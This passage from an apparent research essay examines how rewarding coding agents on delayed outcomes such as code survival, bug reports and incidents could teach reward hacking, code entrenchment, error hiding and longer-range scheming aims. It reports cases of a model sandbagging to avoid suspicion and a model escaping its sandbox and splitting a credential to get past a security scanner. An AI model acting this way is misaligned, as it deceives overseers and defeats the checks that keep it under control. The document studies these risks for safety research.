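Surrogacy has to hold for every new version, and it fails if a version changes the later outcome in a way that the early measurements don't capture. Suppose the new agent gets fewer early fixes because it discards errors, as the payment client did, and nobody notices its faults in the first two weeks. Changes without an early fix might then cause incidents 1.5% of the time instead of 0.5%. The index would still predict a fall in the overall incident rate to 0.85%, but the actual rate would rise to 1.75%.

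Athey and colleagues give a similar example from advertising. In data on informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement attracts more clicks without making anyone want the product, so a prediction based on clicks would overestimate sales. Adding the time people spend on the website would reduce the error, because clickbait is less likely to raise both clicks and time spent.

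An evaluator who uses the index to compare two versions may happen not to meet such a case, but training pushes the model towards them. Each update favours whatever raises the predicted outcome, whether or not the code improves, and hiding a fault for two weeks may be easier than avoiding it. The trained model may also produce combinations of early measurements that are rare in the older data, so the index has little basis for predicting their outcomes. Adding more surrogates prevents some of these failures, but any measurement the designer leaves out can allow another.

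### Predicting which changes will cause incidents

Software companies already predict whether a code change will cause problems later. An early study of this approach, *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Just-in-Time Quality Assurance*, covered six open-source and five commercial projects. Its models predicted whether a change would cause a defect with an average accuracy of 68%. Reviewers following the models' ranking could have found 35% of the defective changes with 20% of the effort needed to inspect every change.

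Meta's version is the Diff Risk Score, which estimates the chance that a change will cause a severe incident. The labels are unusually good because Meta's experts investigate each incident and identify its cause by hand. Abreu and colleagues trained on 855,282 changes, 1,981 of which had caused an incident, and tested on later changes. One model was a logistic regression on about a dozen features, such as the size of the change, the author's experience and whether the file had been involved in an earlier incident. The best of the other models was a 13-billion-parameter language model already trained on Meta's past changes. The researchers trained it further to write 1 after a change that had caused an incident and 0 after one that hadn't, and used the probability of a 1 as the risk score.

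The table gives the share of incidents that a company would have caught by holding back the riskiest changes.

| Predictor | Riskiest 5% held back | Riskiest 10% | Riskiest 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Logistic regression | 18.7% | 27.9% | 84.6% |
| Language model trained on incidents | 26.2% | 42.3% | 88.5% |

In another part of Meta, whose changes were not in its training data, the language model caught 39.4% of incidents at the 10% level, compared with 26.3% for a regression model already in use there.

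These are large improvements on chance, but nearly all the changes the model flags are harmless. About 80 of the 9,050 or so changes it rated riskiest (the top 5% of the test set) caused an incident, or one in 113. This is good enough for deciding where to be careful. Meta (2025) reports that, during a sensitive period in 2024, the score let engineers release more than 10,000 changes that a code freeze would previously have blocked, with minimal effect on its services.

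The company now also uses the score to decide which changes can skip human review. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines the score with fixed rules and a language model that reads the code. The system has reviewed more than 535,000 changes. These changes were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents at one fiftieth of the rate. According to the paper, this is not a causal estimate, and much of the gap must come from selection, because the system approves only changes that look safe. In the 2024 test, before any automated review, the safer half of changes caused about an eighth as many incidents as the riskier half.

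### Predicting the test result before the agent finishes

Another kind of predictor is meant to estimate the ordinary test reward before an attempt ends. *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) stops a group of attempts at the same task after 40 turns. A judge model then scores each unfinished attempt on weighted criteria for that task, such as whether the agent has found the relevant code or checked its edits. That score replaces the test result as the reward.

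A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, wrote the criteria in advance by comparing earlier attempts whose test results it could see. The researchers kept a new set of criteria only if it ranked those attempts more accurately. They trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model on 250 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and repeated the experiment with three different divisions of the benchmark.

| Training method | Test tasks solved |
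|---|---|
| No further training | 44.5% |
| Whole attempts, rewarded by test results | 49.7% |
| Same reward, but updating only on the first 40 turns | 49.8% |
| Attempts stopped at 40 turns, rewarded by prediction | 51.6% |

At a matched point in training, training with the predicted reward had used 52.7% fewer tokens than training with whole attempts. This saving is better established than the 1.9-point advantage, because the paper's margins of error don't include variation between training runs.

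The predictor did this although it agreed only modestly with the tests. It ranked the passing attempt above the failing one in 60.9% of 21,938 pairs, where guessing would give 50%. On attempts collected before training, it had ranked 72.9% of pairs correctly. Yao and colleagues caution that the two figures aren't directly comparable, but one reason for the gap is that, during training, the model's attempts become less like those the criteria were based on.

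A weak predictor can still help because it provides a signal where the tests give none. Training on test results discarded 34.3% of groups because every attempt in the group had the same result, compared with 9.9% for the predicted reward. Some of the disagreement between the predictor and the tests may reflect good work that the tests don't measure.

Early prediction shortens the wait for a reward that already exists. Extending it to later outcomes would be much harder, because the criteria come from comparing several attempts at the same task with known results. A project releases only one version of each change, so there is usually no second version whose later outcome can be compared.

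### What a predictor can add to a reward

A reward has to rank different versions of the same change, but Meta's figures measure how well a score ranks unrelated changes. Many of the features in Meta's regression, such as a file's incident history or whether it belongs to a critical service, depend mainly on where the change is. Eight attempts at the payment task would nearly all edit the same file, so those features would cancel out when the trainer subtracted the group average. The remaining features, such as the size of the change and the number of files, would mostly teach the agent to make smaller changes. The regression does not take the code itself as input, so it would not detect the discarded error.

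A language model that reads the change might notice it. But Meta's model also reads the title and the list of commands the author ran to test the change, and a coding agent would write both. In training, the agent could lower the change's risk score by describing the same code more reassuringly.

A predictor may also fail on a model it hasn't seen. Wang and colleagues tested a critic trained only on real outcomes, without the 24 behaviours. When it picked one of four attempts, it beat a random choice by 7.0 points on attempts by Claude Sonnet 4.5 but did 8.1 points worse than random on those by Claude Opus 4.5. Adding the behaviours gave gains of 3.9 and 2.6 points. Training keeps changing the model, so a predictor used in the reward would need frequent retraining. Some real outcomes should be held out of that retraining to check whether the predictions are getting less accurate.

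Under those precautions, a predictor could reasonably carry a small weight in the reward, to separate attempts that all pass their tests. The incidents themselves are of little use except for evaluation. At the time of Adams and colleagues' study, Meta's tool for automatic code changes was landing about 3,000 changes a week. At a severe-incident rate of 0.17%, it would take more than two and a half years to show that a new version of such a tool had cut the rate by a fifth, even if every change went into the comparison.

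Meta therefore judges changes in groups, by the prompt that produced them. The tool uses prewritten prompts for particular kinds of change, such as removing dead code. A prompt's changes can skip human review only if, over the past 60 days, they caused no incidents and had low rates of reverts and human rejections. An incident-free record is weak evidence that a prompt is safe if it has produced few changes, since it takes about 1,760 changes without an incident to show, with 95% confidence, that the incident rate is below 0.17%. Reverts and rejections are more common than severe incidents, so they can reveal a bad prompt much sooner.

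## How an agent could score well later without writing better code

Severe incidents are hard to train on because they are rare, whereas every merged change gets a code survival figure within weeks. With that much data, an agent can learn any way of raising that figure, including writing code that lasts because it is too much work to remove, even if it isn't good.

### What counts as entrenchment

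An agent entrenches its code when it makes the code costly to change or remove, so that the code lasts whatever its quality. For this to be the case, three things have to be true:

- Changing or removing the code costs more than it would for another version that does the same job and that the agent could equally have written.
- The extra cost brings no benefit to the people who use or maintain the code.
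- Training made code of this kind more common because it lasts longer.

A published interface isn't entrenchment just because it is hard to change. If forty modules and a partner company call the shop's charge function, renaming it would take days, but every caller can rely on it staying the same.

Code debt can be just as hard to remove as entrenched code, but it has a different origin. A model trained only on tests may write a tangled module because nothing in its reward discouraged it, and that is code debt. It becomes entrenchment if tangled modules spread during training because they survived. This can happen without the agent planning to protect its work, since training can strengthen a habit that serves none of the model's own goals. Nobody can tell code debt from entrenchment by reading one module. A developer would have to train two versions of an agent, one with a reward for survival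 and one without, and compare how long engineers take to replace the code each writes.

### Three hard cases

Suppose the agent adds a test that requires the payment client to write exactly "attempt 2 of 3" to the log. Any replacement client that words the message differently fails the test, so an engineer has to copy the old wording or rewrite the test. That extra work is unnecessary unless the shop's alarm searches the log for those words, in which case the test helps prevent a change from breaking the alarm.

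Agents do write such tests. In *SpecGuardBench* (2026), four coding agents wrote checks from written specifications, and none produced faithful ones for more than 63% of the 291 tasks. The checks that rejected correct code asserted more than the specification required. People write such tests too. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026), which calls them overspecified, cites an OpenAI audit of 138 benchmark tasks that one of OpenAI's models did not reliably solve. At least 59.4% of those tasks had tests that rejected working solutions. An overspecified test alone is therefore weak evidence of entrenchment.

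Agents' tests can also be too loose. In an example from *SWE Atlas* (2026), GPT-5.4's tests for a mail-handling function still passed after the researchers replaced the whole function with a line that returns zero. Tests like that don't constrain later changes to the code. A reward for survival could lead agents to write strict tests more often, and a trainer who carries earlier tests forward should leave out those the agent wrote.

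The second case is a private helper library. Suppose the agent writes its own functions for dates and money, though the project already has a package for each, and calls them in 200 places. Removing them means editing all 200. The library is worth having if it rounds money correctly and the existing package doesn't. If it only duplicates the package, it adds nothing useful, but every new call still makes it more likely to survive. Current agents seem unlikely to do this on their own, since they tend to reuse their own functions less as a chain of tasks goes on. In *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?*, even showing them the full source of those functions barely increased reuse.

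The third case is a style that only the same model handles well. Suppose that model needs 4 hours to rework a module and anyone else needs 15. Whether the module is entrenched depends on whose hours count, and for most projects that should include engineers and models from other companies. An owner who stays with one supplier would not notice the extra hours until she wanted to switch. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) cites economic work showing that switching costs give sellers power over locked-in customers, and that sellers first invest in winning customers and then profit from them. The style would be a fair trade-off, though, if the model failed more often with plainer code.

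### Four hours and fifteen hours

In an example with invented numbers, replacing the shop's flawed module would save 10 hours of later work. The agent could have written the module as clean or tangled code, with the same flaws either way. The clean version takes 4 hours to replace, so the owner replaces it and saves 6 hours overall. The owner keeps the tangled version because it takes 15 hours to replace, which would mean a net loss of 5 hours.

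| Version | Value of replacing it | Cost of replacing it | What happens | Survival reward | Cost to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and clean | 0 hours | 4 hours | It stays | 1 | 0 hours |
| Flawed and clean | 10 hours | 4 hours | Replaced | 0 | 4 hours |
| Flawed and tangled | 10 hours | 15 hours | It stays | 1 | 10 hours |

Among the flawed versions, the reward goes to the one that is worse for the owner. Suppose a group of eight attempts contained two that were sound, three that were flawed and clean, and three that were flawed and tangled. The two sound attempts and the three tangled ones would survive and get the same positive advantage, so training would make the tangled modules more likely by as much as the sound ones.

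In general, code stays when the effort of replacing it, $C$, is at least as large as the value of replacing it, $V$. Writing better code lowers $V$, and tangling it with other code raises $C$. The flawed but clean module would survive if fixes brought $V$ down from 10 hours to 4, or if extra dependencies brought $C$ up from 4 hours to 10. The survival reward is the same either way, so training will tend towards whichever the model finds easier.

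Tangling changes the outcome only when $V$ is between 4 and 15 hours. The owner keeps both versions if the flaws are smaller and replaces both if they are larger. Better coding agents may narrow this range. If they cut replacement times to a fifth, the tangled module would take 3 hours to replace, and the owner would replace it. But the time people need to understand and review the replacement would probably shrink less.

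However, the agents that do the maintenance may not remove bad code, even when removing it takes little work. *To Add Is Machine, To Delete Is Human* (Ebrahimi, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) studied benchmark tasks that five leading models had all solved. On an average task, the models' patches kept 28% to 35% of the lines that the developers had deleted. Of all passing patches, 29.0% kept the logic that the developers had removed and put a condition or bypass around it.

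*RepoClean* (Yuan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) put code that projects had deleted back into newer versions, where it broke existing tests, and measured how much of it agents removed. Three models removed 28 to 37 percentage points less of the old code when the instructions didn't ask for a cleanup than when they did. If the shop asks such an agent to stop the double charges, it may add a check to the checkout and leave the faulty line in the payment client, so the line survives without any tangling.

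An agent could also raise its survival score by putting new functions in files that people rarely open. In the first of the two survival studies by Rahman and colleagues, a file's size and recent changes were better predictors than the agent's code itself of whether later commits would modify that code.

No published experiment appears to have trained an agent to make its code last and then measured how hard that code was to remove. The argument that such training could lead to entrenchment is based on the arithmetic above and on habits agents already have.

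### Fewer visible errors, less risky work and features nobody asked for

A reward based on bug reports rises when users see fewer errors, whether or not the code has fewer faults. A payment client that crashes on a timeout would get a report the same day. The version that returns an empty result instead got its first report in week 5. A fault can also stay hidden until after the trainer stops counting reports.

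AI-written code may already hide its own failures more often than human code does. *AIRA* (Parris, 2026) ran a rule-based scanner over 955 files attributed to AI and 955 human files, looking for problems such as a function that reports success after a write has failed. It found 0.435 serious cases per AI file and 0.242 per human file. Parris suggests that training on human ratings causes the difference, because people mark down a crash more than a wrong result. The study can't test that explanation because it doesn't compare models trained in different ways.

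Tests would correct little of this. According to *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), tests never ran 81.0% of the lines that agents had added inside Python's error-handling blocks, or 82.3% of the lines that raise an error.

When the reward depends on incidents, an agent can score well most easily by avoiding work that could cause one. It could leave the payment client alone, or add a feature but leave it switched off. The clearest observed case is Composer, which learned to put off risky edits by asking questions.

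A second case comes from Zhong, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *CROCODIL*, who trained a 7-billion-parameter model called Olmo 3 to make smaller edits. They multiplied a score for how small the edit was by a score for building and passing tests:

$$R = \frac{1}{1+0.33\,D_m/D_h} \times \left(0.2\,b + 0.4\,p_{\text{old}} + 0.4\,p_{\text{new}}\right)$$

$D_m$ and $D_h$ are the sizes of the model's and the developer's edits. $b$ is 1 if the code builds, and $p_{\text{old}}$ and $p_{\text{new}}$ are the pass rates on tests of existing and new behaviour. A perfect edit as large as the developer's earns 0.75, while returning the function unchanged earns almost 0.6 if the code still builds. Unchanged functions built in fewer than 40% of cases, which weakened the incentive to leave them alone. The trained model still returned about a fifth of the functions unchanged, and it sometimes skipped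 a requested renaming. Its edits also became much smaller, and more of them passed their tests on code by other models. The reward therefore worked overall, but it also led to some avoidance.

An agent will do better on follow-on tasks if it has already built what they require. For example, if the follow-on tasks in training often add refunds, instalments or a second payment provider, an agent that prepares for all three will do well on any of them. But a real shop may want only one, and would have to maintain the other two. Building ahead sometimes helps, as it did in SWE-Maintain when earlier changes reached the functions the next task needed. It becomes wasteful when requests are much more predictable in training than in real projects.

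Without such a reward, agents rarely finish the next task by accident. In *Do Modifications Made by Coding Agents Make Subsequent Software Maintenance Harder?*, only 10 of 647 clean starting points already passed the next task's tests. But agents tend to add structure. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) found that, under repeated requests to improve code, agents added far more than they removed and split functions much more often than they merged them, even without clear evidence that the design needed it. They sometimes undid their own edits.

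### Models and their own code

When the same model writes the code and does the follow-on task, the code can score well because it is familiar to that model. In practice, the same model often does both. Rahman and colleagues found that when an agent modifies agent-written code, it is almost always the agent that wrote it.

The most direct evidence comes from Zhong's team. They had five models write 20- to 200-line functions in Rust, then had each model make the same change to every version. On a scale where 0 is the smallest edit on a task and 1 the largest, Qwen3.5 averaged 0.24 on its own code and between 0.27 and 0.38 on the others'. The four open-weight models changed their own code less than another model's in 14 of 16 pairings, and 7 of those differences were statistically significant. The fifth model, Claude Haiku 4.5, did not show this pattern.

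Smaller edits don't necessarily produce better results, and models did not always pass the most tests on their own code, so this kind of favouritism would raise survival more reliably than follow-on success. The paired experiments described earlier don't settle the question, because their agents inherited only human code or their own, never another model's.

Models are also poor at recognising their own code. *Style, Not Self* (Barkhordar and Thapa, 2026) asked five models whether they had written single solutions to short Python problems. Their balanced accuracy was between 49% and 58%, where guessing gives 50%. When models chose the better of two unlabelled solutions, only Claude Haiku clearly favoured its own. It picked its own code over DeepSeek's 75.2% of the time, while Gemini picked Claude's in 63.4% of the same pairs. Removing comments, documentation and other surface style eliminated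 the preference. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) similarly found that GPT-4 overrated its own code by a negligible amount.

A larger effect appears when a model judges its own work in the same conversation where it produced that work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to write patches and rate how likely they were to be correct. In a fresh conversation, models rated a working patch above a broken one 99% of the time. When they rated a patch in the same reply that contained it, this fell to 89%, mostly because broken patches got higher ratings. Simply telling a model that it had written the code made little difference. A successor that starts in a fresh conversation should avoid most of this effect.

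An agent may still overlook its own mistakes. In *FeatureArc* (2026), agents built features in stages, and in 94.9% of cases where a stage failed, they never noticed the earlier error. The cause may be carelessness rather than favouritism towards their own code, since agents may miss other models' errors just as often.

The table separates what agents already do from what a reward has taught them. A behavior in one group isn't always in the other, and only avoiding risky work has been found to result from training.

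| Way to a better score | Seen in agents' work | Learned from a reward of this kind | Parallel among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the cost of removal | Overspecified tests, old code kept behind new conditions | Conjecture | Sellers who profit from customers' switching costs |
| Hiding errors | More often in AI files than in human ones | Conjecture | Workers with a bonus for accident-free months who don't report injuries |
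| Avoiding risky work | Questions instead of edits, functions returned unchanged | Observed | Surgeons judged on death rates who turn away the sickest patients |
| Building ahead of requests | Structure that the design doesn't need | Conjecture | Engineers who prepare for customers who never come |
| Familiarity | Smaller edits to a model's own code | Conjecture | People who keep investing in a failing plan because they chose it |

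### A different successor model

A trainer can have another model attempt the follow-on tasks, so that code isn't rewarded for a style that only one model handles well. The same model should do the follow-on tasks for every attempt in a group. Otherwise, some attempts would look worse only because the model that followed them rewrites other models' code more heavily.

This works only to the extent that models differ. All five models that Ebrahimi's team examined tended to leave old code in place, so swapping one for another would do little to keep bad code from surviving. Models also pick up each other's habits from the code they read. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), leading closed models saw code in which weaker open-weight models had cheated on the tests, and some then wrote cheating code themselves. They copied cheats that looked like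 reusable test infrastructure more readily than commands that simply ended the program. A successor that copies a questionable pattern may pass its task and so raise the reward for the patch that introduced it. Code that two models can easily extend may also still be hard for people to extend.

Another option is to restyle the code before a successor or judge reads it. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), small style changes that preserved the code's behaviour made judges more accurate and less able to recognise their own work. But some cues remain after restyling. After Barkhordar and Thapa stripped the surface style, a simple trained classifier still identified GPT-5's code at least 93% of the time. Long training against a successor of the same model could teach an agent to use those cues, even though models can't name them when asked. Stripping comments also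 removes information the next reader needs.

### Removal cost as a penalty

The most direct remedy is to subtract $\mu$ from the reward for every hour that replacing the module would take. In the earlier example, the flawed and clean module then gets $0 - 4\mu$ and the flawed and tangled one gets $1 - 15\mu$, so the clean one scores higher when $\mu$ is more than 1/11, or about 0.09. At $\mu = 0.1$, the clean one gets −0.4, the tangled one gets −0.5, and the sound module gets 0.6.

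This penalty would also apply to the published interface. If replacing the charge function takes 30 hours because it has forty callers, even perfect code there earns −2. The trainer should therefore penalize only the hours beyond what a reference version would take, which requires a good reference version. The penalty also rewards writing less code, including less error handling, and a model might learn to leave out part of the job, as the model trained by Zhong and colleagues did when it left some functions unchanged.

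The work needed to replace the module is even harder to measure. A trainer would have to have an agent replace it and count the hours or tokens used, but agents are bad at removing code. Yuan and colleagues tested seven models on cleanup tasks, and the best, GPT-6 Astra, fully resolved 23% of them. One model deleted a method that the project still needed, then wrote a test that only checked that the method was gone. A failed removal may therefore be due to the agent's lack of skill rather than to tangled code. A trial on the day of the merge also misses the calls that other developers add later, which make a private library hard to remove.

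Making agents better at deletion would also reduce what an agent gains from tangling its code, because the code would be easier to remove. Ebrahimi and colleagues added 12,800 deletion examples to the training of a 7-billion-parameter model. The model's tendency to keep unwanted code fell by 13.9 percentage points, and its score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 5.3 points. They tried this at only one scale, but the method needs no new reward.

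### Mixing several signals

The last counter-measure is to combine signals, so that a trick that raises one lowers another. This can still fail if the signal being gamed keeps much of the weight. Suppose follow-on tasks succeed 75% of the time on the clean but flawed module and 50% of the time on the tangled one. Survival is 0 for the clean module and 1 for the tangled one, and it has weight $w$ in the total. The clean module scores $0.75(1-w)$ and the tangled one scores $w + 0.5(1-w)$, so the clean one scores higher only when $w$ is below 0.2.

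Mixing signals also fails when one trick improves several of them at once. An error that nobody sees leads to fewer bug reports and fewer fixes, so more of the code survives. In the payment example, the error also caused no incident until the provider slowed down, and only the follow-on task exposed it before a customer did.

*The Verification Horizon* argues that no fixed reward stays effective as the model it trains gets stronger, so the checks have to change along with the model. For delayed and downstream signals, that would mean changing the successors and follow-on tasks during training and keeping some measurements out of the reward. One good measurement to hold back is how long engineers take to replace the agent's code. If that time increases with each new version of the agent while the survival score rises, the trainer has reason to suspect entrenchment. This check also gets weaker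 each time the trainer adjusts the reward to improve the replacement time, because the replacement time then influences what the agent learns.

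## Whether rewarding later outcomes gives agents longer-range aims

When a trainer discovers a trick months later and penalises it, the agent may drop the trick or learn a version that takes longer to detect. In 2022 Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training language models on human ratings, argued that repeated corrections like this could produce systems that plan much further ahead than their developers intended.

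An aim here is an outcome that a model's choices steer towards even when circumstances change. A habit can lead to the same outcome in familiar situations but doesn't adjust to new ones. The further ahead the outcome is, the longer-range the aim.

### Christiano's software-writing AI

Christiano imagines a business that wants an AI to write good code. The AI has learned a great deal about code, servers and users from quick feedback, but it understands long-term planning no better than a person does. The business can train it with process-based feedback, where people judge the code without running it, by reading it and asking the AI to explain its decisions. Or it can use outcome-based feedback, where people run the code, monitor its use of resources and look at what users say in the first hour after release.

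The argument has five steps:

1. Running an engineer's code is a very good way to evaluate it, and it matters more as the engineer's skill outgrows the reviewer's. Businesses will therefore feel pressure to use outcome-based feedback.
2. Rewarding good results in the first hour also rewards software that hides trouble, for example by altering logs or by faking and destroying user reports.
3. The business finds out about some of this much later, perhaps because customers stop coming back. It labels those incidents as bad examples and trains on them.
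4. The AI may learn to leave the measurements alone, or it may learn to interfere with them only in ways that nobody will catch. Either lesson avoids the penalty.
5. An AI that has learned to avoid being caught later now has a long-term goal, although the business only wanted a short-term task done.

If the business keeps training away every problem it can detect, only the problems it cannot detect or correct will remain. Christiano compares this to overfitting, in which a model does well on its training examples without learning the rule behind them. The business wanted an AI that does nothing bad, but trained it on whether anyone eventually noticed something bad.

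In the payment example, a trainer who counts complaints for one hour would reward the client that discards the timeout error. If the trainer extends the count to 90 days, which covers the double charge in week 5, the agent could respond by raising the error or by treating an order as paid whenever the third try times out. In the second case, no customer would pay twice or complain, and the shop would discover the missing money only when it drew up its annual accounts.

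The fifth step seems the weakest, because this last version doesn't require planning. Training could strengthen the habit of writing "paid" after a timeout just because code with that habit wasn't penalised. To show an aim, the agent would have to change its behaviour when circumstances changed, for instance by hiding the loss somewhere else once it learned that the shop does its accounts every month.

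### What the penalty selects for

Christiano adds that the shift could happen without training on the incidents. If 5% of AI systems had long-term goals and 95% had short-term ones, the short-term systems would keep taking quick opportunities to tamper and getting caught, so developers would end up selecting the 5%.

As an invented example, suppose 95% of systems are short-term and 5% are long-term, and each round of corrections halves the ratio of short-term to long-term systems. After five rounds, that ratio would fall from 95:5 to about 3:5, so long-term systems would make up about 63% of the total.

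The example leaves out the systems the developers want, which don't tamper at all. Suppose these honest systems make up 1 part in 100 at the start, and systems that tamper beyond the point of detection make up 5. If developers never catch the long-term tamperers, corrections affect neither group and the ratio stays at 5 to 1. If developers catch them in one round out of five, and halve their share each time, the honest systems overtake them after 15 rounds. The outcome therefore depends on how common each kind is at the start and how often long concealment fails. No one has measured either number. With a 90-day wait in each round, 15 rounds would take about 3.7 years.

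Training usually adjusts one model instead of choosing from a population, so the percentages represent different ways that model could come to behave. Gradual updates may not explore those behaviors in proportion to any fixed starting percentages.

### Objections in the same discussion

A participant in the discussion objected that businesses would have to ignore a problem that costs them money. Carbon emissions mostly harm people other than the emitter, but a misaligned AI would harm the company using it, much as a dishonest employee or shoddy accounts would, and companies take costly steps to avoid those problems. The participant also doubted that AI systems could hide their tampering well enough, because near-perfect concealment would be hard even for a superhuman system, and some of the effects would come to light and alarm people.

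Christiano agreed with much of this. He expected tampering to affect profits, and he didn't expect AI systems to be very good at it until they were trained to be. But he replied that a company can protect its profits without solving the problem, because a little further training will usually make a capable model stop showing any fault common enough to cost money. The company then has no commercial reason to check whether the model has stopped or has only become more careful about hiding the fault. He thought developers would probably adopt a proper fix if one were fairly easy. Without one, he expected competition to favour the organisations most willing to train the symptoms away.

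He also said that learning whether training produces models that refrain from tampering or models that would tamper given a safe opportunity could settle part of the dispute. He thought researchers could most likely measure this by experiment but might easily fail to reach clarity or agreement. His rough guess in 2022 was a 40% chance that tampering with measurements would become a significant problem under the training methods of the time.

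Another participant questioned whether training would continue after release, suggesting that the AI would arrive like a consultant with thousands of years of experience and learn little on the job. Christiano replied that a company would have reason to resume training as soon as the system misbehaved in use. Since then, at least Cursor has moved toward continued training after release, with Composer.

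### Which early steps have happened

Composer's training closely resembles Christiano's example of outcome-based feedback, including the hour in which users respond. Companies use such feedback because it improves their products, so the first step of the argument holds.

The evidence for the second step is mixed. Composer learned to keep likely failures out of its reward, but it did not falsify any record. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recounts a clearer case of concealment from Anthropic's documentation for its Claude Mythos model. The model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. This shows that a model can reason about being caught, but not that it learned to do so from quick outcome feedback.

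For the third step, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work alone for very long periods. When OpenAI gave some staff access to it, the model did things that the tests before release had not caught. In one case, staff had told it to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a pull request on GitHub, so it spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and opened a public pull request. In another, a security scanner blocked an action because it contained a login credential, so the model split the credential in two and rejoined the pieces while the program ran.

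OpenAI paused access and turned the failures it observed into new evaluations. It also trained the model to remember instructions during long runs and added a monitor that reads the whole sequence of actions and can stop the session. When staff replayed earlier situations with these safeguards, the monitor caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those it missed were low severity. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored access.

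A model that had learned to get around the safeguards unnoticed would have left the same clean record, so we can't tell from the record which of Christiano's two lessons the model learned. OpenAI did reduce its dependence on the answer by adding a monitor instead of relying on training alone. The incidents are evidence of persistence within a task, with no sign of any aim beyond finishing it.

### Long episodes and goals that outlast them

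Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes training a model on long episodes from a model acquiring goals that extend beyond the episode. Christiano's fifth step conflates the two. In a month-long episode, for example, the consequences of an action a full month later still affect the training update, so training directly penalises a model for ignoring them. But it gives the model no reason to value anything that happens after the month ends, and it penalises sacrificing reward within the month for something later. The same holds for an episode of five minutes or a year.

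The return $G'$ in the payment example has this structure. It extends to the outage in week 9, so an agent trained on it has a reason to avoid outages in the first nine weeks, but the reward gives it no reason to care about week 10. Christiano's worry is thus partly about an aim that lasts only as long as detection, which the developers can extend, and partly about an aim with no end point. Training on later outcomes directly encourages only the first.

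Carlsmith still thinks that longer episodes raise the chance of goals beyond the episode, at least somewhat. A model trained on them gets more practice reasoning about distant consequences and predicting them, so it would already have more of the skills needed to pursue an unintended long-term goal. He also suspects that a model used to looking a year ahead would more easily start looking ahead indefinitely than one used to five minutes, but he calls this intuition hazy and cannot justify it. One possible argument for it is that training favours simple goals, but he doesn't see why "five minutes" would be much simpler than "a month".

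He separately considers developers who use short episodes to create a long-term aim on purpose. A company that wants an AI to maximise next year's profit can't wait a year for each reward, but it can reward actions that look likely to lead to profit and hope that the AI comes to pursue the profit itself. For coding agents, the nearest equivalent is a grader or risk predictor that scores a patch on the trouble it will probably cause.

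Basing the reward on an assessor's judgment of a plan's long-term results avoids the delay, but Carlsmith expects it to shape the model's long-term goal less precisely. An assessor may correctly predict that a plan will succeed in three years but miss the harm it does to other people, which a reward based on the actual outcome could reflect. The model might instead learn to please the assessor. Rewarding a model sooner therefore doesn't guarantee shorter-range aims, because what the assessor looks at also matters.

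### How long training episodes are now

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the alignment and safety of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, thinks the length of each training attempt limits the danger. In a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted that developers might easily, by accident, train models to deceive. But he did not expect reinforcement learning on year-long attempts, and guessed that they would last "a week or a month at most". The natural prediction is then that a model learns to cheat in whatever way scores well at the end of that time. A plan to take over the world would need a much longer-range goal.

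Shah knows of no argument that rules out deception learned on short tasks carrying over to long ones. He considers that outcome plausible but not the default. He was giving his own opinion, not Google's.

Robert Wiblin, who hosted the episode, gives a lower limit of a week at most for now in his summary. Public figures for coding agents are far below both limits, and most attempts in Beam's training lasted only minutes. OpenAI writes in a post that its long-running models may act on their own for hours, days or even weeks, but this describes how people use the models. A model can work for longer in use than it did in training, so the post is not evidence that OpenAI trains on episodes that last weeks.

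Rewarding downstream signals would lengthen an agent's horizon by very different amounts, depending on the signal. The reward for a follow-on task in a sandbox arrives a few hours after the patch, even if the task represents a request that a real shop would make in week 2. A count of reverts takes up to 90 days, and incidents may take longer. The signals with the longest delays are also the hardest to train on, which limits how strongly a trainer could push agents towards month-long aims.

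This difficulty limits Christiano's route less, because the trainer needs only a collection of old incidents labelled as mistakes, not a reward for every attempt. A few cases, each found months later, could teach a model that people eventually check.

### Fitness-seeking models and calendar time

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) starts from models that already cheat to score well. Redwood, a nonprofit that studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, calls a model fitness-seeking if its aim is to do well in training and evaluation, or something very close to that. Its earlier essay, *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), distinguishes several versions of this aim. The table compares two of them with scheming, in which a model behaves well in training in order to gain power later.

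| What the model aims for | How far ahead the aim reaches | Whether developers would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | Until that reward is settled | Probably, at first |
| Influence over what the AI does once it is in use | The current round of selection, or the whole time in use | Hard to notice, since the model avoids anything that might get it replaced |
| Long-term power | Decades or more | Hard to notice, since the model can wait |

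Many fitness-seeking aims are short-range in calendar time. In training, a model's score depended only on the fairly immediate consequences of its actions, so the model has no reason to care what people find out years later. Redwood sees this as a safety advantage, because a model that cheats openly when it doesn't mind being caught next month gives its developers a warning.

Developers can lose that advantage by training against the misbehaviour they catch because, as Christiano argued, this favours models that wait or take more care to hide their misbehaviour. Redwood describes a developer who must choose between deploying a visibly misaligned model, training harder against the warning signs and falling behind competitors. Keeping some good measurements out of training lets the developer continue to see the problem but doesn't fix it.

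How far a model's aims extend also depends on what it treats as its episode. Redwood defines an episode as the set of actions whose reward depends on the same result, however many conversations they span. If a company trains its agents on the success of the whole codebase over a quarter and gives each one part of the credit, agents that would otherwise look after their own scores have a common interest, including in hiding one another's mistakes. Rewarding an agent for its successors' success need not create this common interest, because if the successors are frozen copies, only the agent that wrote the patch gains when they succeed.

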